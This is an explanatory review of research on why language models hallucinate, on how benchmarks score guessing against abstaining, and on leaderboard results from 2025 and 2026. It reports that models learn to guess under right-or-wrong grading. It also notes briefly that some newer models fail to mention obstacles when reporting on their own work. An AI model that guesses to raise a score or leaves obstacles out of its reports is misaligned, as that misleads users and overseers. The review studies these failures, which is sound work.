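The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose a model's training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 people's birthdays appear only once. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model makes about 20% of its birthday statements about such people, whose birthdays it can only guess. Only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false, and the model's error rate on birthdays is about 20%.

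Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that appeared in *Nature*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples. The third term shrinks slowly as N grows, so the guaranteed minimum can be well below 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 8% with a million birthday mentions and about 18% with 100 million. The figure also assumes that people ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text. A quiz about celebrities would produce fewer errors, and one about people known only from their obituaries would produce more.

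Kalai and Vempala's most restrictive assumption is that the training text gives no clue to which unseen statements are true, so each is, on average, equally likely to be true. In reality, a model might narrow down someone's birthday from their star sign. They also assume that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training text contains no errors. The assumption about errors makes their result stronger, since errors would normally add to the false outputs.

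The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. It therefore doesn't explain invented references, since most published papers appear repeatedly online, in CVs, indexes and other papers' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because their networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

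Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that errors rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the errors in some cases, as the formula allows.

### Recognizing a valid statement

Kalai and colleagues also connect writing true statements with recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model trained on and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that:

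error rate ≥ 2 × share of wrong labels − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

In the birthday example, 20% of the true statements are about people the model has never seen. The model gives these statements a very low probability, so it labels them false. True statements make up half the test, so the model gets 10% of all labels wrong, and doubling that gives 20% again.

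The proof depends on calibration. If 20% of real text consists of statements to which a calibrated model assigns a very low probability, then about 20% of its output must also consist of such statements. Few of them are true, so most of that 20% is false.

This second theorem also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Suppose a simple model predicts each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of", those two words don't show whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so the model will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, but a better model would. Likewise, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better models can remove errors like these,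 but they can't supply facts that were never written down, such as an unrecorded birthday.

The theorems also allow for a finished chatbot that avoids errors, because post-training can change how often it makes a claim at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a trivial model that never errs. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed list of questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This model isn't calibrated in the theorems' sense, because its output doesn't resemble ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

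But giving up calibration may not be enough to eliminate false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that makes false statements must innovate, and a model that innovates, calibrated or not, will very probably make some false statements. More training data doesn't change this as long as the model keeps innovating.

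But the result depends mostly on these assumptions. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and few of them are, no model can do better than chance when it produces something new. Real models can do better than chance, for instance by correctly adding two numbers that nobody has added in print. The result is convincing for birthdays, but much less so for everything a chatbot might write.

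### Grading that rewards guesses

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that picks a random date when asked for someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, any answer that might be right scores higher on average than an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies out of 10. By its rubric, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select for guessing when they use such scores to choose training data, methods and models.

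The older remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

average score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For guessing to be worthwhile only above some confidence t, L/(1 + L) must equal t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The table shows what happens to a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

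| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2.) Kalai and colleagues also propose that test designers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want this done in the benchmarks that developers already care about, because separate tests for hallucination get little attention.

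The remedy requires a model whose confidence estimates are accurate. This is compatible with the first theorem, which links calibration to false outputs, because a model can correctly give each of 365 dates a 1-in-365 chance and then reply that it doesn't know. Even with accurate estimates, a threshold doesn't bring the rate to zero. At t = 0.75, the model should still give answers that it gives an 80% chance of being right, and one in five of those will be wrong.

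Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the method improved all four scores.

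The method also scored higher when the prompt set no penalty for errors, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had changed the method to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. The result shows only that a second attempt helps. Without the method, stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

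The trial shows that scoring can discourage a developer from adopting a useful method. It doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, since nobody has trained the same model under two different leaderboards. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may lack guidance on when to answer in ordinary use.

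Penalties for wrong answers can create a different problem by letting a model score well without answering anything. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), models are told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, and the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models tested, though none of them came close to abstaining that often.

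### Proofs that errors are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion by a different route. They treat a language model as a computer program that turns a question into an answer, and the truth as another function that gives one correct answer to each question. The model hallucinates if it ever departs from that function. They then construct a truth that defeats every model on a list:

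| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **5** | 2 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **3** | 8 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 3 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal gives the correct answers. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The method works for an endless list of models and questions, as long as a program could generate the list. Training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

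A small change to the argument gives every model in the list infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong on every question from the second onward, and so on. The list can contain a single model, so for any model there is some possible set of correct answers for which it makes infinitely many errors.

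The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on chatbots, because it defines the correct answers to differ from the ones the models give. Nobody has reason to think that birthdays or drug doses follow such a pattern. The argument also applies to any computer program that answers questions, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to language models.

Xu and colleagues give more practical examples, such as listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. At 40 letters there are more than a trillion strings, far too many for a model to write out, but the model could truthfully say that the list is too long. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a search engine.

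A model that fails on infinitely many questions can still fail extremely rarely. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many, but only about one question in a million is that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as anyone likes, even when the impossibility theorem holds.

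"Enough" training data may be an enormous amount, since their proof assumes no patterns in language that a model could use to learn faster. The proof also excludes the case Kalai and Vempala describe, in which the training data is incomplete. Suzuki and colleagues are right that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see, but their theorem doesn't show that developers can get rid of those errors.

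OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that false outputs aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model that can search can correctly answer many questions it would otherwise decline. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favors a made-up answer over abstaining. Search also doesn't prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

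### Training models to abstain

Developers can apply the same scoring during post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *KARL* (2026) reports that when right answers earned a point and everything else earned nothing, accuracy rose steadily but abstentions soon fell to zero. This supports the argument about grading more directly than any comparison of leaderboards does, because here the scores changed the model's behavior.

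*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. If a model fails to find the right answer to a question but sometimes abstains, this training makes abstention more likely, whereas right-or-wrong scoring would treat its abstentions and errors alike. Models often have internal signs that they lack the information, which this training can use.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, measured the drawbacks of such training. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying score for "I don't know".

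| Model | Score for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Before training | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| | −0.5 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| | 0 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| | 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% |
| Granite, 2 billion parameters | Before training | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| | −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess scored 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, on average. When abstaining also scored −0.5, it had no advantage over a blind guess, and both models stopped abstaining. When abstaining scored 0.3, Granite abstained on every question.

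Qwen did better at 0.3. Its right and wrong answers each fell by 17 percentage points, so it lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost more than two right answers for each error. Whether the trade is worth it depends on the use, because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for differences of several points.

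In training on open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never output "I don't know", so the program had hardly any abstentions to reward, and the model never learned to abstain. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Its wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

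Abstaining can lose far fewer right answers when a model is usually wrong anyway. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a different reward on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had rarely abstained. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its total right answers fell by less than 15%. If it had originally attempted almost everything, its wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 78 to about 30, and its right answers from 22 to no fewer than 19.

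Fixed rewards can also make a model abstain too often early in training. In *KARL*'s experiments, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell under scores of 1, 0 and −1. Once the model abstains every time it responds to a question, all its responses get the same score, so training has no better response to reinforce and the model stops improving.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, addresses this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Abstaining earns a base reward of 0.1 if the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is 90%, and 0.8 if the chance is 20%. The program lowers this reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

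## Tests of what models recall without sources

On recall tests, the best models gave fewer false answers in late 2026 than a year earlier. Some improved mainly by answering more questions correctly and others mainly by abstaining more often, but only abstaining directly lowers the "hallucination rate" that appears in most headlines. But in 2025, two new OpenAI models gave more false answers than an older one. Several leading models still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

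### PersonQA and the alarm of 2025

Much of the belief that models were getting worse comes from one test, PersonQA, OpenAI's private set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card listed hallucination rates on PersonQA of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. The next month the New York Times reported that AI was becoming more powerful but its hallucinations were getting worse.

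The card also gave each model's accuracy. If its hallucination rates are shares of all questions, the other columns follow:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong ÷ responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true and false ones. That is correct but not very reassuring, since most of the extra answers were false. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, because smaller models know less.

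A later test, AA-Omniscience, supports a weaker form of the alarm. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Jackson and colleagues' figures from the test imply that o1 gave false answers to 45% of all questions, o3 to 54% and o4-mini to 60%. So o3 gave about a fifth more false answers than o1, rather than twice as many. The two tests give different results for the small models. On PersonQA, OpenAI had reported a rate of about 15% for o3-mini, an earlier small model, which was about a third of o4-mini's rate. On AA-Omniscience, o3-mini gave false answers to 62% of questions, slightly more than o4-mini.

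PersonQA scores also varied for the same model. In August 2025 OpenAI published a card for two models that anyone can download, with hallucination rates of 49% for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for gpt-oss-20b. The same card put o4-mini at 36%, although the April card had put it at 48%. The questions, the prompt, the grading or the model's settings must have changed. A gap of about ten points between two cards is therefore weak evidence that one model is more truthful than another.

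### SimpleQA and a model that abstained

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their trial, dates from late 2024. OpenAI's researchers collected the questions to be hard for GPT-4. In September 2025, in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI used the test to compare two small models working without web search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
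|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model was slightly more accurate, but the newer one gave about a third as many false answers. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If both models could recall the same facts, only about 4% of the answers that the newer one withheld would have been right. It lost far fewer right answers by abstaining than did the small model that Jha and colleagues trained. That model was choosing among four options, so even its blind guesses were often right.

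OpenAI picked this example to support its argument about guessing, so an outside check is useful. On AA-Omniscience, o4-mini got 25% right and 60% wrong at high effort, while GPT-5 mini, the same model as gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 24% right and 41% wrong. The share of wrong answers fell by about a third, compared with two thirds in OpenAI's example. OpenAI's larger models changed less. o3 got 38% right and 54% wrong, and GPT-5 got 41% right and 49% wrong.

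SimpleQA is now less useful for comparing the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of its questions correctly in the trial by Kalai and colleagues. The questions and answers are also public, so they may be in training data.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of AA-Omniscience, released on November 16, 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues built an automated system around GPT-5 that drew facts from authoritative sources, wrote a question about each, and revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tested the questions on models from many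 developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

The model being tested is told to give only the answer, and another model then puts each response into one of four categories. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replied that it wasn't certain without checking a reliable source, the grader would mark the response as not attempted.

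The grader is lenient toward hedging. In one sample case, a model responds that it doesn't know who invented a famous thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grader counts the response as not attempted. The grader is strict in other cases, marking "1.5" as incorrect when the right version number of a piece of software is "1.5.0".

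The main score, right answers minus wrong ones, is now called the net score and runs from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer neither raises nor lowers it, and counts the same as an abstention in the hallucination rate.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got more questions right (39%, against 36%). Those two scored lower because they guessed more. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

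### Working out the missing figure

Announcements often give only two of the three figures that matter, but the third follows from them. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum effort setting. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones:

false-answer share = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions

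hallucination rate = 12 ÷ (100 − 79) = 12 ÷ 21 = about 57%

Both published figures are rounded, and dividing by a number as small as 21 magnifies the rounding error, so the true hallucination rate could be from 51% to 63%.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro two days after the test, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave its accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 40% of all questions. The article mistakenly described the 88% as a share of the model's total answers, but a model that is correct on 54% of questions can't be wrong on 88% of them. Its net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, confirms the 40% figure.

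Google's newest models are at the other extreme. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current board. Even without their accuracy figures, the top net scores limit how many questions they could have answered correctly. The three highest net scores belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the lowest of those is 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of at most 64 can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, so its false-answer share must be between about 1% and 4%.

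The table lists these results in order. Each date is when the score was current. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much working a reasoning model does before it answers. A dash marks a figure that can't be calculated from the published ones.

| Date | Model and effort | Test version | Right | False answers, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
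| Nov 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5, high | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.2, extra high | 1 | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 1 | 46% | 33% | 61% |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra high | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
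| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 1 | – | – | 51% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 1.1 | – | – | 59% |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 1.1 | at most 66% | 1–4% | 4% |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1.1 | at most 66% | 1–4% | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

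### Knowing more and guessing less

False answers became less common in this table, but the hallucination rate shows no such trend outside Google's models. Claude 4.1 Opus gave false answers to 31% of the questions in 2025, and Fable 5.2 to 12% a year later, while the hallucination rate of Anthropic's best model rose from 48% to about 57%. Fable 5.2 gave fewer false answers because it answered more questions correctly, failing on 21% instead of 64%. On the questions it failed, it was no more likely than its predecessor to decline to answer. The two models were tested on different versions of the test, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

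Google's improvement in early 2026 came almost entirely from abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear on the same March 2026 board, so they were tested on the same questions. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of false answers fell from 40% to 22%. The share of questions on which the model abstained or gave a partial answer rose from 4% to 22%. The Chinese developer Z.ai made a larger change between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, cutting false answers from 64% to 25% while accuracy slipped from 29% to 27%.

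These comparisons are the best evidence that a developer can remove a large share of false answers while losing few right ones. They also suggest that the older models' guesses were mostly wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld about 18 more answers per 100 questions than its predecessor and lost hardly any right ones, whereas it would have lost many if those guesses had had a 40% chance of being right.

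Hallucination rates for OpenAI's models have risen and fallen with no smooth trend. On the March board, GPT-5 had a rate of 82%, GPT-5.1 had 51% and GPT-5.2 had 80%. GPT-5.5 reached 86% in April. Artificial Analysis (2026) then reported a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, both at maximum effort, alongside a modest rise in accuracy. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59%. Differences in effort settings explain some of these swings.

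*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes GPT-5.5 as having difficulty "distinguishing between what it does and doesn't know". The test can't quite establish that, because a model may have a usable internal sign that it lacks a fact and still answer if its training rewarded answering. The speed of the changes makes this explanation more likely. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost the ability to detect gaps in their knowledge after GPT-5.1 and regained it with GPT-6 Astra, but a change in what post-training rewards could easily produce that pattern.

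### Differences between developers

When the test came out, Anthropic had the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 26% for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that guessed most. A year later the positions had reversed, with Google at 4% and Anthropic's best model at about 57%. xAI's rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20, which Jackson and colleagues listed as the lowest of all in April 2026. A developer's reputation for honest or careless models can therefore become outdated within months.

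The ranking also varies by subject, so the overall score doesn't show which chatbot makes up the fewest medical facts. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

The test also has no single best model today. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 false ones. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort gives at most 66 right answers and no more than 4 false ones, and leaves about a third or more without a full answer. The net score favors Fable 5.2 because an error subtracts only as much as a right answer adds. If an error subtracted five times as much, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 60, or 19, and Gemini 4 Carbon would win as long as it got more than about a third of the questions right.

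Developers now have a commercial reason to care about abstention, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. For a model that gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong and abstains on the rest, an extra guess raises the index score only if it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. It is unknown whether this has changed how any developer trains its models. AA-Omniscience was already part of the index by March 2026, before GPT-5.5 reached 86%.

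### Whether size and effort help

Larger models know more, but they don't necessarily guess less. The clearest comparison is within one family, because its members share a developer and probably much of their training. These are the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the March 2026 board:

| Parameters | Right | False answers, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 80% |
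| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 80% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 89% |

The largest of the four models answers more than twice as many questions correctly as the smallest and gives somewhat fewer false answers, yet it has the highest hallucination rate. That rate alone would suggest that making the model larger had made it less truthful.

Very small models can score well on the hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. The lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' board in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Models of that size on the March board mostly got under 7% of the questions right, so MiniCPM5-1B almost certainly achieved its low rate by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third on the current board at 8%.

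Greater effort usually raises accuracy, but its effect on guessing differs from one model to another:

| Model | Effort | Right | False answers, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28% | 62% | 86% |
| | Low | 37% | 47% | 76% |
| | High | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | No reasoning | 29% | 43% | 61% |
| | Medium | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| | Extra high | 44% | 45% | 80% |
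| Claude Opus 4.6 | No reasoning | 45% | 42% | 76% |
| | Maximum | 46% | 33% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47% | 45% | 85% |
| | High | 56% | 40% | 91% |

A little reasoning removed many of GPT-5's false answers, but more reasoning brought a few back. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning from medium to extra high produced six more right answers per 100 questions but also seven more wrong ones, so the highest setting is not necessarily the safest. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave hardly any more right answers, but it declined to answer many more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

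Gemini 4 Carbon seems to behave more like GPT-5.2. Its hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 11% at high effort. The same report listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% at maximum effort. A hallucination rate is therefore incomplete without its effort setting, since changing the setting can affect the rate as much as changing the model.

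### When the questions change

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that no longer separated the models because too many models answered them correctly. It also dropped the 600 questions it had made public, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models scored lower on the new version, and the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

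Dropping easy questions affects the three figures differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. If the testers remove 40 questions that it got right, nothing about the model changes:

| | 100 questions | 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 33% |
| False-answer share | 20% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The hallucination rate stays the same because it doesn't count right answers. So the removals alone can't explain why OpenAI's rate rose from 51% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, although the new and corrected questions might. The removals would normally make a new model look worse on accuracy and false answers. Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% on version 1.1 is therefore a bigger improvement over Fable 5.1's 67% on version 1 than it appears, unless the corrections helped it a great deal.

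The grader changed as well. The first was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. By the summer of 2026 the grader was Gemini 3 Flash, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis says that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point. But AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its own scores could have shifted more.

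Scores had drifted even before then. Gemini 3 Pro's net score was 13 in November 2025 and 16 the following March, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 39% to 41%, although the models were the same. Regrading or corrected questions are a more likely cause than chance, because Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and got almost the same score each time. A difference of two or three points over a few months is too small to count as progress.

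The leaderboards can also contain errors. In March 2026 Claude 4.1 Opus had the lowest listed hallucination rate, 0%, but the zero was probably a missing value. The model's rate at launch was 48%. A model that never gave a false answer would also have a net score equal to its accuracy, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8, far below its accuracy.

### Leaked questions and hard ones

A model that has seen the test questions and answers during training gets an inflated score, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When version 1.1 came out, it compared the 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole, but it is weak evidence about leaks because no developer had had time to train on the new public set. Repeating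 the comparison a year from now would be more informative, because a model trained on the public questions would score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones.

More recent training data may also help newer models do better, but it can't explain much of the improvement on version 1, where fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information that first became available in 2025.

The way the testers chose questions may slightly exaggerate progress. They tried candidate questions on existing models and used the results to keep the set difficult. Those models missed some questions by chance, and a later model would get some of these right, so it would score a little higher even if it knew no more. SimpleQA has the same problem because its questions were chosen for being hard for GPT-4.

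The difficulty of the questions matters more for anyone who wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case. Few people ask a chatbot such things. If one in ten of someone's questions were this obscure, and Fable 5.2 answered all the others correctly, it would give about one false answer per 100 questions, instead of the test's 12.

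The prompt works in the opposite direction, because it tells the model that saying it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. People rarely add this when they ask a question, and a model that abstains under this instruction may guess without it. Compared with everyday use, then, the test probably has harder questions and more cautious models. It also covers only questions in English, mostly from American, British and other English-language sources, and it rules out web search, which many chatbots use for questions they can't otherwise answer.

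## Tests with documents, web search or missing material

Giving a model a document or a search engine prevents many false outputs, but not all. When summarizing short news articles, most leading models of 2025 added unsupported material to 1% to 5% of their summaries. On longer and harder texts, several of the same models did so in more than 10%. With web search, models cite real sources much more reliably, but the sources often don't support the claims. OpenAI's models have become much better at noticing a missing image, but its newest ones more often fail to mention obstacles when they report on their own work.

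A model can fail a recall test because it never learned the fact, but in a grounded test the fact is in the text it has been given. If an article gives the right date for a merger and the summary gives the wrong one, missing knowledge can't be the cause. More knowledge wouldn't prevent such an error, and it gives the model more facts to add that aren't in the text, so there is no reason to expect scores on the two kinds of test to rise together.

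Grounded tests are also harder to grade. A recall test has a short answer key, but grading a summary means comparing every statement with the source. Testers usually have another model do this, and its mistakes matter most when error rates are low. If the grader wrongly rejects one good summary in 100, a perfect model will have a measured error rate of 1%.

### From news articles to chip manuals

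Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a client's documents, has ranked models on summarization since 2023. It gives every model the same texts, with instructions to use only what they contain. A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, however many errors each one contains. Refusals don't count as errors, but a separate column shows how often each model produced a summary.

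The original test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some models rejected some of them, so the company scored everyone on the 831 that every model had summarized. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 12, 2025 allows a fair comparison of generations, because the documents and the grader were the same for all:

| Developer | Older model | Rate | Newer model | Rate |
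|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 17.4% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 14.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview) | 2.6% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 5.9% | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |

Anthropic's and Google's models improved a great deal. OpenAI's had little room to improve, and its two models differ by only about four summaries out of 831. OpenAI's progress wasn't steady either. Its reasoning model o3 failed on 6.8% of the documents, more than three times the rate of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-5 failed on 4.9% at its minimal effort setting.

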